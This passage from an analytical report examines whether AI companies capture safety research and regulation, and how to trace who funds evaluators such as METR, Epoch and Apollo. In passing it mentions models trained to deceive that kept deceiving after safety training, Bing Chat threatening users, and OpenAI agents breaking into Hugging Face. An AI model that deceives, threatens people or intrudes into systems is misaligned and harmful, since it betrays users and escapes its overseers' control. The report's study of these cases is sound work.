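A second group of critics thinks the warnings themselves are the strategy. Kayser-Bril (2026) argues this in *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, written for AlgorithmWatch, a group that monitors automated decision-making. He writes that until a few years ago, policymakers took "AI risks" to mean proven problems such as discrimination. In March 2023 Elon Musk and other executives called for a moratorium on new language models, but none of them kept to it. That September the president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated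 a warning about extinction that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had signed. Seconds later she praised the voluntary rules AI companies had designed in the United States. Within months, according to Kayser-Bril, she was pushing to weaken the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI.

He doubts that the executives planned this in a secret meeting, and thinks they more likely saw that the story was working and kept telling it. The safety frameworks fit his account reasonably well, since most cover catastrophes but not discrimination.

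The sequence of events is weaker evidence than it looks, because von der Leyen could have had other reasons for each step. It is also odd for a company to choose a distraction that invites such heavy regulation. Kayser-Bril points out that even the nuclear industry always minimised the risk of catastrophe. He takes the contrast as a sign that AI companies have found a new trick, but it might equally mean that some executives believe what they say.

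### Safety rules as a weapon against rivals

In October 2025, David Sacks, a venture capitalist and then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means that a regulator or its rules serve the regulated industry rather than the public. Pietsch (2025), in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*, reports that Sacks also blamed the company for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting startups.

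The economic reasoning behind this accusation is sound. Suppose a compulsory audit costs $5 million. A company with $10 billion in revenue would spend 0.05% of its revenue on the audit, and a startup with $20 million in revenue would spend 25%. The large company might welcome an audit requirement even if the audit did nothing for safety.

Sacks has since become more specific. In July 2026 he objected to labelling Chinese open models, which anyone can download and modify, as tainted by intellectual property theft. He said in *David Sacks Warns Anthropic Doesn't Want Competition* (2026) that American startups build on those models and that Anthropic "doesn't want to have the competition". In September he told Anthropic and OpenAI that they were free to slow down, but should stop asking in return for an antitrust waiver, which he said would let them "form a cartel", and an approval process that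 would override product liability. Constantin (2026) adds in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that Sacks questioned METR's independence.

Other critics describe a whole network. In *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026), the Foundation for Freedom Online, a group that campaigns against online censorship, describes a loop in which AI companies commission evaluations, safety organisations publicise alarming incidents, philanthropists subsidise journalists who cover those incidents, and public fear gives the evaluators more power. Some investors in AI companies also fund the bodies that assess those companies, which the next section covers. Some supporters of regulation also distrust the companies' motives. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, wants AI regulation but does not want Anthropic and OpenAI to write it.

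Much of the evidence for a network consists of who has worked with whom. People in a small field tend to know each other, so these links would exist whether or not the network distorts anything. Some claims go further than the evidence. *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026) reports Sacks's suggestion that a researcher's resignation from Anthropic, which had prompted new calls for reform, was "orchestrated". Sacks is a venture capitalist and may have his own reasons to prefer rules that are easy on startups.

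### Safety work as a response to real danger

The companies' defenders have a simpler explanation. If AI might be dangerous, somebody should study the strongest models before release, when only their developers have them. A company that sincerely feared its own product would fund much the same research as one that wanted to look good.

A post by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, provoked Sacks's 2025 attack. 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke* quotes Clark calling AI "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine". The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"* reports that he found the attack "perplexing". *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* (Nolan, 2025) reports that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also rejected the charge.

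Denials are easy to make, so actions that require a company to sacrifice something are better evidence. Anthropic sued the US Department of Defense, which had designated it a supply chain risk, and won a preliminary injunction in March 2026. The Institute for Law & AI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* places the dispute within a debate over questions such as whether the military may use language models in lethal autonomous weapons. Few companies would sue such a large customer for publicity alone, although the dispute concerned military use rather than the safety of the models themselves.

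Companies have also published results that embarrass them. Yew and Judge cite a 2024 study led from Anthropic, in which Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to deceive and found that safety training did not remove the deception. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI gave outside investigators access.

Microsoft's Bing Chat is an example on the other side. It sometimes threatened its users in 2023, and *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) points out that Microsoft fixed the problems but never published a report on their causes. A finding that a model can deceive people also makes the model look capable, so a better test of candour is whether a company reports dull failures that only make its product look bad.

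### What 100 news articles can show

Abeba Birhane of Trinity College Dublin and six colleagues tried to collect the evidence for regulatory capture more systematically. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius et al., 2026) lists 27 mechanisms in five categories: direct influence on policy, conflicting roles, market influence, evading the law, and influence over knowledge and public debate. Several involve legitimacy infrastructure, including funding research, sponsoring events, setting standards through consortia, and "ethics washing", which means posing as a guardian of ethics or safety without meaningful action.

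The team tried the list out on 100 news articles and found 249 instances. It drew 25 of the articles at random from 100 that researchers had shared in a private forum. To find the other 75, it searched Google News for coverage of AI policy around three global AI summits and the final negotiations on the EU's AI Act, and got 24,629 results. It kept only Reuters stories with words such as "OpenAI", "antitrust" or "summit" in the title, which left 683. It judged 181 of those relevant and credible from their titles, and sampled 75 of them.

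The results depended heavily on how the team chose the articles. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the articles from the forum but only 3% of the Reuters articles. Officials moving between government and industry appeared in 24% of the forum articles and 5% of the Reuters ones.

Two researchers coded each article separately. They chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles, some of the same ones for 44 and none of the same ones for 35. They then discussed each disagreement and dropped labels when one of them still thought the evidence insufficient. For example, one researcher had coded a partnership between the French AI company Mistral and a German defence startup as economic coercion of a government. The team narrowed that category to explicit threats and removed the label. Discussion catches mistakes, but it can't show that a different pair of readers would have settled on the same 249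 labels.

Birhane and colleagues say that they did not try to measure the extent of capture, and that their results cannot link any mechanism to a regulatory outcome. Uneventful cases, such as meetings with regulators where an AI company got nothing, are mostly missing, as they are from the Science for Profit Model. The paper still calls on policymakers to treat capture as an emergency, which may be right but does not follow from the count. The list is most useful as a guide to what to look for.

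### How well the tobacco comparison holds

The comparison with tobacco works well for how companies use their research funding. Tobacco companies showed juries a list of the universities they had funded, and Google has publicised how many papers on responsible AI it releases each year.

The timing fits less well. Tobacco companies started their research committee in the middle of a crisis, within weeks of the Plaza Hotel meeting. The Partnership on AI began in 2016, when public opinion of technology companies was only starting to worsen, two years before Mark Zuckerberg apologised to Congress for others' misuse of Facebook.

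Industry control over research looks weaker in AI than it was in tobacco, at least from the outside. The tobacco industry's research council refused to fund proposals that acknowledged that smoking was dangerous, and lawyers often made the funding decisions. AI companies pay people to find dangers in their models. Google's instruction about a positive tone shows that managers sometimes interfere, but it applied to the company's own scientists rather than to university grant recipients.

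The products differ too. Cigarettes kill people who use them as intended, and research could not have made them safe. Lucas Perry, who interviewed Abdalla for the Future of Life Institute, observed that taking real responsibility would have meant dismantling the tobacco industry, whereas technology companies might only have to give up some profit. Research could make AI safer, so a company can want it for ordinary commercial reasons. Abdalla and Abdalla accept that the harms technology companies do are harder to trace to a cause, and that most people think these companies have done more good than harm.

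Industry influence on research is a worse problem in AI than in tobacco because of access. Anyone could buy cigarettes and test them, but AI companies can choose who may study their systems, which lets them influence critical research without paying for it.

The largest difference is that tobacco companies denied the dangers of their products, while the heads of some AI companies warn publicly about certain dangers of theirs. In 2026, however, experts for Meta and YouTube told a court that the evidence was too weak to blame the companies' products for addiction, a defence that Kayser-Bril traces back to the tobacco industry.

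Casper and colleagues found the same demand for proof in debates about AI's extreme risks. In 1965 a cancer doctor told Congress to take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". In 2024 members of Congress made a similar argument against SB 1047, and a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz made one against new AI rules in general. An article by 17 researchers also called for a high standard of evidence before far-reaching AI policy. The article did not disclose that five of them had ties to companies, including Meta. Its use by tobacco's defenders does not make the argument wrong, and Casper and colleagues warn against lumping together everyone who makes it. Parts of the AI industry also play down extreme risk while others warn about it, so a theory of the industry that covers only one of these groups will mislead.

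### Where the accounts disagree

More than one account can be true. Amodei might sincerely fear AI and also prefer rules that hurt his competitors. Without internal documents, outsiders can rarely establish what executives want, but they can observe what companies do and what happens to the people those companies fund.

| Observation | If the aim is reputation | If the aim is distraction | If the aim is to beat rivals | If the danger is the reason |
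|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawmakers propose a binding rule | Companies oppose it and offer a voluntary code | They accept rules on future catastrophes and resist rules on present harms | They back it if it costs rivals more | They back it even if it costs them more |
| A funded study finds a fault in the funder's model | It appears late, or in softened form | It appears if the fault makes the model look powerful | Faults in rival and open models get more attention | It appears promptly, even if the fault is dull and bad for sales |
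| A safety measure would delay a product | The company announces the measure, then weakens it | Warnings continue and the product ships | The company accepts the delay if rivals must wait too | The company sometimes waits alone |
| Researchers without industry ties assess extreme risk | No clear prediction | They worry much less than tied researchers | They worry less than tied researchers | They worry about as much |
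| The threat of regulation fades | Safety spending falls | Warnings become rarer | Warnings become rarer | Spending follows the models' abilities |

There is already some evidence on the first row, and it is mixed. SB 1047 would have required only basic documentation and review from the largest AI companies, and only for a narrow class of models. Large parts of the industry fought it "with all their might", according to the AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation*. This opposition fits the reputation account best, but it also fits the rivalry account, since a rule for the largest companies gives them no advantage over small ones. It counts against the view that fear of catastrophe drives the whole industry.

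If Sacks describes their requests correctly, by 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI were asking for government approval of advanced models. Companies that only wanted to avoid law would hardly ask for that. The request fits both a wish to hold back rivals and a real fear of the technology, and how the companies responded to a refusal would help show which was behind it. If a company slowed down without the antitrust waiver while its competitors carried on, it would be hard to describe it as building a cartel.

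### Writing a claim that evidence could refute

"AI safety is captured" is too vague to test. A usable claim has six parts, illustrated here with the AI Safety Fund, a grant programme announced by the Frontier Model Forum.

1. **The body.** The claim concerns the fund's grants to researchers, not AI safety in general.
2. **The funder.** Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI provide part of the money.
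3. **The funder's interest.** It should be something the funder stands to gain or lose. These companies might prefer voluntary frameworks based on evaluations to binding law.
4. **The expected effect.** Agenda bias would be one possibility, with researchers who receive grants writing more about evaluations and less about enforcement or liability. Outcome bias would need a separate claim, because it needs different data.
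5. **A comparison group.** Applicants who narrowly missed a grant would be ideal. If the fund does not name them, publicly funded researchers of similar seniority in the same field are the next best choice.
6. **The finding that would refute the claim.** The investigator might decide in advance that the claim fails unless grantees shift toward evaluations by at least 10 percentage points more than the comparison group.

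Suppose evaluations made up 40% of the grantees' papers before the grants and 60% afterwards, while the comparison group's share rose from 35% to 50% over the same period. Then 15 of the grantees' 20 points probably reflect a change in the whole field. The remaining 5 fall short of the threshold, so the claim fails. Without the comparison group, the 20-point rise would have looked like strong influence. These numbers are invented; later sections cover real results on research topics.

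The Grey Hoodie counts can also test the claim that technology companies single out ethics researchers for funding. The obvious comparison group is AI professors in general, whom Abdalla and Abdalla counted too. Of the 83 with known funding, 48 (58%) had received company money, the same share as among ethics professors. Of the 66 computer scientists who did not work on AI, 29 (44%) had. Companies seem to have favoured people in a field useful to them, whether or not those people studied ethics.

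That result is evidence against targeting, but it isn't decisive. With only 33 ethics professors, the margin of error is about 17 points either way, so a moderate preference for funding them could have gone undetected. The groups also overlap, since many ethics researchers work on AI. Similar funding rates don't show whether the money affected ethics research strongly or not at all. The counts predate most of today's safety research, so anyone making a claim about AI safety would need new counts.

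The most common mistake is to interpret every result as support for one's own view. A critic can call a company's warning a distraction and its silence a cover-up, and a defender can call every safety grant proof of sincerity. This is much harder to do if researchers write down, and preferably publish, what finding would refute their claim before they collect any data.

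## Tracing who pays AI safety organisations

A safety organisation can truthfully say that it takes no money from AI companies and still depend on them. A search limited to direct payments would miss free use of the companies' models, donations from their employees, and grants from a foundation that owns AI shares, which may be the organisation's largest funder.

### How company money and favours arrive

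Some organisations accept direct payments from AI companies, such as grants, donations and contracts, while others don't. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* reports that Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks AI progress, takes money from large AI companies and that METR refuses it. Researchers can also receive company money through the Frontier Model Forum's grant fund.

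Gifts in kind are harder to value. AI companies have given METR model access and "significant free tokens", the units in which they meter the use of a model. Suppose an evaluator has a cash budget of $10 million, none of it from AI companies, and uses free tokens that would have cost $2 million at list price. The companies then supply 17% of its total resources. The list price overstates what the gift costs the company, but it can understate how much the evaluator needs the gift, because nobody else can sell it access to an unreleased model.

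Donations from staff and founders used to be small, but they may soon exceed all other funding. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already* that each founder holds about 240 million shares. All seven have promised to give away 80% of their wealth. At Lichtenberg's valuation, that is about $78 billion, or eleven times what Coefficient Giving has paid out in its history. The promises aren't legally binding, and much of the money may go to other causes, such as malaria. But KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* describes nonprofits already preparing to expand.

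Anthropic's safety framework recommends that outside bodies review companies' safety claims, and requires that those reviewers have no financial interest in Anthropic. But Transformer quotes Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic and led the framework's latest revision, as acknowledging that the company's employees could become "a major source of donations" for the nonprofits best placed to do such reviews.

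Finally, a foundation may hold shares in an AI company and fund safety groups out of its wealth. In 2022, for example, companies run by Sam Bankman-Fried invested $500 million in Anthropic while his Future Fund was making grants to AI safety groups. When his cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, collapsed that year, promised grants never arrived, and the bankruptcy estate reclaimed some that had already been paid. The AI shares did not cause the collapse, but recipients learned how closely their budgets depended on his fortune.

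### Where to look, and in what order

A search for an organisation's funders can reasonably start with what the organisation publishes about itself and end with documents that became public only because someone forced their release.

| Record | What it shows | When it appears | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| The organisation's own funder list | Names, sometimes dates and amounts | When the organisation chooses | Small gifts, contracts, earlier versions of the list |
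| Funders' grant databases | Amounts, purposes, sometimes personal ties | Usually within months | Unpublished grants, and all other funders |
| US nonprofit tax returns | Total income, top salaries, grants paid out, a private foundation's investments | Up to 22 months after a grant | The names of a public charity's donors |
| Lobbying and transparency registers | Clients, spending, subjects | Quarterly in the US, yearly in the EU | Most money for research and events |
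| Election filings | Donors to candidates and political committees | Monthly to half-yearly | Donors to nonprofits that fund those committees |
| Stock-market prospectuses | Large shareholders, who controls the company | Shortly before a listing | Most holdings below 5% |
| Court exhibits and leaks | Contract terms, emails, motives | Often years later, or never | Anything that nobody sued over or leaked |

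Funder lists vary widely in quality. METR names many supporters but gives no amounts. Epoch AI's *Funders* gives dates and amounts for every donation of $70,000 or more. It includes five grants from Coefficient Giving between March 2025 and October 2026, totalling $34.6 million. The last grant made up nearly two-thirds of that, so a list saved in September 2026 would have shown just over a third of the total.

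Payment rules also change, so it helps to keep dated copies. METR's founder, Elizabeth Barnes, once described a rule that let employees of AI companies donate within limits. By March 2026, METR was telling Transformer that it took nothing from AI companies, their executives or people it worked with directly on major risk decisions, and that its practice was even stricter. METR's *Why donate?* now excludes any donation "made by or at the direction of" a frontier company's employees. Anyone assessing an old METR report should use the rule that applied when METR wrote it.

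Grant databases can reveal information that tax forms don't require. In 2017 Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient) gave OpenAI $30 million. It disclosed on the grant's web page that Karnofsky, then its head, lived with two OpenAI researchers, one of them Dario Amodei, and was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Karnofsky and both Amodeis now work at Anthropic, which the Amodeis helped to found. Few funders disclose this much, and a database covers only what its owner chooses to publish.

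The name of the listed funder can also be misleading. Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, give through a foundation called Good Ventures. Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point* explains that Good Ventures has no staff and that the couple work closely with Coefficient, which they co-founded. An investigator therefore has to search for both Good Ventures and Coefficient, and in older records for Coefficient's former name, Open Philanthropy.

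Tax returns can disclose grants long after they are made. A US nonprofit must file within four and a half months of the end of its financial year, and can get a six-month extension. If a foundation's year runs from January to December, a grant it made in January 2025 might not appear until November 2026. A private foundation has to list its grants and investments, but a public charity can leave its donors' names off the public copy of its return. Donors are also harder to identify when they give through an intermediary. METR directs most donors to every.org, which combines their gifts and passes them on in batches, so every.org's tax return would show a grant to METR but not the individual donors.

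Some money may never appear on a charity's return. In October 2026 Anthropic committed 5% of its shares, subject to stockholder approval, to a new Public Benefit Fund. That is $50 billion for every $1 trillion of Anthropic's value, and the board may add 2% for every 50% rise in that value above a baseline. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) explains that the fund is a limited liability company wholly owned by Anthropic, rather than a charity, so that it can switch between different forms of giving. That may be a sensible reason, but such a company files no public charity return, so outsiders will depend on what Anthropic and the recipients choose to disclose.

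Lobbying registers are quicker but narrower. American lobbyists report each quarter who paid them and which subjects they raised, though not what they argued for. In the European Union's register, a nonprofit has to name a contributor only if the gift exceeds both €10,000 and 10% of its budget, so eleven companies paying 9% each could anonymously fund 99% of the budget.

A prospectus, the document a company files before selling shares to the public, gives more information about who controls the company than about its philanthropy. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a trust of "financially disinterested" people elects most of the board, while a company owned by the founders casts 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Figures prepared for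 investors can also show charitable giving before any charity reports it. In *Anthropic’s Big Charity Bill for Shareholders*, Weinberg found a large non-cash charity expense in the numbers Anthropic shared ahead of its listing.

Court documents can expose a critic's funding as well as a company's. In 2025, during its litigation with Elon Musk, OpenAI subpoenaed several nonprofits that had criticised it and demanded information about their funders. Journalists may learn something from such requests, but a small charity that has to hire lawyers to respond may become more careful about whom it criticises.

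### A worked example of exposure through shares

A hypothetical evaluator has a budget of $10 million and accepts nothing from AI companies or their staff. A foundation provides 60% of that budget and holds 70% of its own assets in the shares of a single AI company. This leaves 42% of the evaluator's budget (60% × 70%), or $4.2 million, exposed to that company.

If an organisation has several funders, the investigator multiplies each funder's contribution by the share of that funder's money that comes from the company, then adds the results. A direct payment from the company counts in full, and a government grant counts as zero.

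The 42% measures how much of the evaluator's budget depends on wealth invested in one company. It does not mean that the company controls 42% of the evaluator, or even knows the evaluator exists, and it does not predict how much the evaluator would lose in a crash. If the share price halved, the foundation would lose 35% of its assets, and if it then cut all its grants in proportion, the evaluator would lose 21% of its budget, or $2.1 million. A foundation that spends only a small part of its wealth each year might not cut any grants.

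The incentive to go easy on the company is smaller still. If a damning report knocked 2% off the company's value, the foundation would lose 1.4% of its assets, and a proportional cut in funding would cost the evaluator $84,000. An evaluator worried about money has much more reason to fear annoying the foundation, which could withdraw all $6 million. So the investigator should look closely at what the foundation's managers want and who their friends and former colleagues are.

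Exposure can also grow without anyone making a decision. Suppose a foundation has $500 million in AI shares and $9.5 billion in other assets, so the shares are 5% of the total. An evaluator that gets 60% of its budget from this foundation is 3% exposed. If the shares rise fifteenfold and nothing else changes, they become 44% of the foundation's assets, and the evaluator's exposure reaches 26%. An estimate that combines a grant from one year with a share price from another can therefore easily be wrong.

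### Good Ventures and its Anthropic shares

Critics believe roughly this has happened at Good Ventures. In a September post, Bass (2026) puts the foundation's Anthropic stock at more than $7.7 billion, up from $500 million about 16 months earlier, and says it makes up most of the foundation's portfolio. He concludes that METR is "on Anthropic's payroll" and calls for a congressional investigation.

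No tax return or company filing confirms either of his figures. They imply a rise of about fifteen times, which is what one would get by scaling up an old estimate in line with Anthropic's valuation. The result might be close to the truth, but it would be wrong if the foundation had sold shares, which it would have good reason to do if it wanted to spread its risk. The $7.7 billion figure remains a critic's estimate until a document gives the number of shares.

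The prospectus may not reveal Good Ventures' Anthropic holding either, since it has to name holders of more than 5% and anyone selling in the offering. Estimates of the founders' wealth imply that a $7.7 billion holding would be about 1% of Anthropic. The listing could still help, because large investors in American listed shares have to report them every quarter, as the Gates Foundation's trust already does. If Good Ventures manages its Anthropic shares itself, they might appear in a filing in February 2027. Its tax return for 2026 might not be available until that November.

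Even if a holding were confirmed, the foundation's portfolio might overstate the exposure of the groups it pays, because Moskovitz and Tuna can add money from their personal fortune. Published totals for their giving also differ. Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* reports that Coefficient has given away $7 billion, most of it from the couple, and is on track to give $2 billion in 2026. Stanford PACS puts the total for the couple's foundation at more than $5 billion, and a comparison Transformer made early in 2026 implies about $4 billion for Coefficient. The figures have different dates and probably count different donors.

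Coefficient Giving forbids its staff to trade shares on a restricted list or invest using confidential information. These rules help prevent staff from profiting personally, but they don't limit what Good Ventures may own. In a 2025 post, Coefficient admitted that it held a concentrated share of the philanthropic money for AI safety and asked other donors to correct its blind spots. It told Transformer that it had raised over $300 million from other donors in recent years, but that money was for global health.

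Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, a group that campaigns to halt the development of advanced AI, has accused Coefficient of refusing to fund her organisation "because they serve Anthropic's interests". Funders turn down applicants for many reasons, so one refusal is weak evidence of that motive. Coefficient's decisions on many applicants who want to slow AI companies down would be stronger evidence.

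### Redwood, METR and Apollo

Redwood Research is the simplest of the three to assess because it runs largely on its grant from Coefficient, so its exposure is close to the proportion of Coefficient's money that comes from AI shares. TNW argues that independent scrutiny of frontier AI is turning into "a derivative of frontier AI valuations". This is an exaggeration for money already granted, because a fall in share prices doesn't cancel a grant, but it is more persuasive for future funding. Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expects AI wealth to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy, but only if both Anthropic and OpenAI list their shares.

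Bass attacks METR more directly than any other organisation, but its list of funders doesn't support his criticism. The list includes the Audacious Project (a funding initiative at TED), the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences and the UK's AI Security Institute, but not Coefficient or Good Ventures. METR also earns a little from a contract with the European AI Office. It could be on Anthropic's payroll in any ordinary sense only if it were breaking its own published rule.

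The list does include weaker ties, though. METR receives money on the recommendation of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main donor, Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, led Anthropic's first large investment round in 2021. METR also thanks individuals from Jane Street, a trading firm that has invested in Anthropic, and takes money from pooled funds, whose original donors could be anyone. Its ban on donations covers employees of frontier companies, but its donation page does not mention investors or former employees. Without knowing the amounts, outsiders cannot tell whether these sources matter.

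These organisations are connected through their staff as well as their funding. METR's technical staff includes Ajeya Cotra, who used to work on AI at Open Philanthropy, and Ryan Greenblatt, who became known for his work at Redwood. An evaluator with no funding conflicts may therefore still share the outlook of people it might need to criticise, which a list of funders won't reveal. METR has a conflict-of-interest policy and promises that its company assessments will disclose any conflict it can't remove.

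Tax returns can miss organisations that operate under a sponsor. Apollo Research, a London group that tests whether models deceive people, started in 2023 as a project of another charity, Rethink Priorities, which received its money and filed its accounts under an arrangement called fiscal sponsorship. A search for Apollo's own American tax return from that period would find nothing, which a careless investigator might mistake for secrecy. Open Philanthropy was an early funder, so Apollo has some exposure through shares.

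Apollo Research also works closely with AI companies. In 2025, it and OpenAI published joint research on training models not to scheme against their users. Joint authorship shows that Apollo had access most researchers lack, but it does not show whether OpenAI paid for the work. Classifying Apollo properly would require knowing its income from AI companies in each year and the value of the access they gave it.

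### FrontierMath

The best-documented case of late disclosure in AI evaluation involves FrontierMath, a collection of very hard, unpublished problems written by mathematicians, which Epoch AI introduced in November 2024. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had solved about 25% of them, when earlier models had managed less than 2%. Epoch did not add a note to its paper thanking OpenAI for its support until after that announcement.

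In January 2025 an anonymous post on the forum LessWrong pointed out that many of the people who wrote the problems had not known about OpenAI's role. Tamay Besiroglu, a co-founder of Epoch, admitted that this was a mistake and said the contract had prevented Epoch from disclosing the partnership until around the time o3 launched.

OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems, owned them, and could see all the solutions except those for a set of 50 that Epoch held back. Besiroglu described a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train its models on the problems. When Epoch later tested the public version of o3, the model scored about 10%. This does not show that OpenAI cheated, because the public model was different from the one OpenAI had tested in December, and OpenAI had probably given the earlier one more computing power. But readers in December could not allow for OpenAI's access, because they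 did not know about it.

Hardly any routine records would have revealed OpenAI's payment to Epoch in time. Because OpenAI was buying something, the payment need not have appeared on a list of donations. On a tax return it would have counted as income from services, with no customer named, perhaps a year or more later. The confidentiality clause might have prevented Epoch from answering a direct question. It is therefore worth asking who owns a benchmark's questions, who can see the answers, and whether any contract restricts what its makers may disclose, since even a refusal to answer the last question is informative.

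Epoch's funding has since become more mixed. Its funder list includes $70,000 from Coefficient for FrontierMath in March 2025, two months after the controversy.

### Coalitions, think tanks and the UN panel

Late disclosure also occurs in advocacy. In 2026 the *San Francisco Standard* reported that child safety groups had joined a California campaign, the Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition, without knowing that OpenAI was funding it. Parents who saw only the coalition's name would have been even less likely to know that a company covered by the proposed rules was paying for the campaign, though this doesn't make the proposals bad.

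Think tanks can receive AI money indirectly. In 2023 *Politico* reported that Open Philanthropy had given the RAND Corporation more than $15 million that year for work on AI and biosecurity, while RAND was helping to shape President Biden's executive order on AI. RAND also receives far larger sums from the US government, so the money would matter more to its AI programme than to RAND as a whole. An investigator should therefore compare such grants with the programme's budget when it is available.

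Journalism about AI has similar ties. Transformer discloses that Coefficient is its primary funder and that Longview Philanthropy, another donor adviser, has supported its publisher, the Tarbell Center. Tarbell refuses money from frontier AI companies and their employees. Transformer's article on Anthropic's donors still reported the complaint that Coefficient serves Anthropic's interests, which is mildly reassuring, but the funding is a reason to check Transformer's account of Coefficient against other sources.

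The United Nations set up its Independent International Scientific Panel on AI to give governments a shared body of evidence, and the panel first met in March 2026. Tech Policy Press' *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* notes that the panel names Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund as funders but gives no amounts. In September the UN acknowledged "conflicts" of interest after a Byline Times investigation. *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, companies it had assessed.

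That is a serious finding about disclosure, but the funding link is indirect. A donor who once financed a company may have given money when it was a charity, as Open Philanthropy did with OpenAI, or may own shares in it today. Only the shares give the donor a stake in the company's share price. The acknowledgement also does not show that the funding changed anything in the panel's report. The panel was poorly prepared to handle conflicts of interest. Oweke, in *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, points out that its founding document left its rules of procedure undefined, whereas the UN's climate panel has conflict-of-interest rules set by its member governments. Tech Policy Press adds that governments appoint the members, so the panel's independence from states is also in doubt.

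### Political groups on both sides

AI money also funds election spending on both sides of the dispute over regulation. Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safety laws. Its employees gave another $401,250 to campaigns backing four such candidates, according to election filings compiled by Transformer. Leading the Future, a super PAC (a committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums), opposes state AI laws. It launched in August 2025 with over $100 million in commitments from donors including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Meta has set up its own super PACs.

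A search under company names alone would miss much of this money. Brockman helps run OpenAI, but he gave as an individual, so his donation is not the company's. American election filings list the employer of anyone who gives a campaign more than $200, so one can find staff donations by searching that field.

Nonprofits' funding is harder to trace. Public First Action, a nonprofit, does not have to name its donors, but the super PACs it works alongside do. If it gives money to one of them, the filing lists Public First Action as the donor, and readers know of Anthropic's part only because Anthropic announced its gift to Public First Action. Anthropic has ruled out using the equity in its Public Benefit Fund for lobbying or political giving, but that promise does not cover the company's cash.

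Each side accuses the other of buying public opinion. Roytburg (2025) reports in *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike* that David Sacks blamed American distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex". Sacks relied on the researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who has mapped hundreds of groups and traced over $1 billion to a few donors, including Moskovitz, Tallinn and Bankman-Fried. Open Philanthropy replied that it supports "thoughtful nonpartisan work" on the risks of AI and believes in AI's benefits.

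The sum is plausible for several very rich donors over many years, but Sacks's evidence that it changed public opinion is weak. He cited a poll in which 83% of people in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, against 39% in the United States. The two countries differ in so many other ways that the gap can't be attributed to grants. Many of these donors belong to the effective altruism movement. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about the movement, argued more convincingly to Roytburg that Americans mostly worry about cheating, bias and lost jobs, while the donors Sacks blames paid for warnings about extinction.

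## Finding industry ties in research papers

A list of an organisation's funders can miss industry ties among the people who write its papers. An author may have held a Google grant at a university, written a study with Meta's staff or spent a summer at OpenAI. To find such ties, an investigator has to collect a set of papers and look up every author. This is a form of bibliometrics, the statistical study of publications and their authors, funders and citations. Abdalla and Abdalla counted ties among professors at four universities, but a count that starts from papers shows more directly who produces the published evidence.

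### Choosing the papers

The investigator first has to define AI safety, because the definition and the choice of venues can change the number of papers about a hundredfold. *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, used a language model to classify 55,794 papers from three leading machine learning conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS) by title and abstract. It counted 2,328 as AI safety, 585 of them from 2019 to 2024. ETO's *AI safety*, a page from Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory, lists 11,829 articles with an American author for the same years and puts them at 21% of the world total, which implies about 56,000. The observatory covers far more venues and probably uses a looser definition. If one company had published 200 papers, they would make up about a third of the 585 but less than 1% of the 56,000.

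Counts that use similar definitions agree more closely. Silva's figure of 6.4% for safety papers in 2025 is close to the 6.1% in the LessWrong post. But Silva's language model had to put each paper in exactly one class, so a paper on how a safety filter treats speakers of a dialect might well be counted under ethics instead of safety.

A search limited to conference papers also misses preprints, workshop papers, reports and blog posts, where researchers publish much of their AI safety work. One remedy is to start from a list of organisations. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* extended an existing set with papers from 35 laboratories and from individual researchers. Company websites need a separate search, because OpenAlex, a free index that many such studies use, contained no Anthropic papers when *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* used it. Researchers who combine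 these sources then have to remove duplicates, because the same work often appears as a preprint, a conference paper and a blog post.

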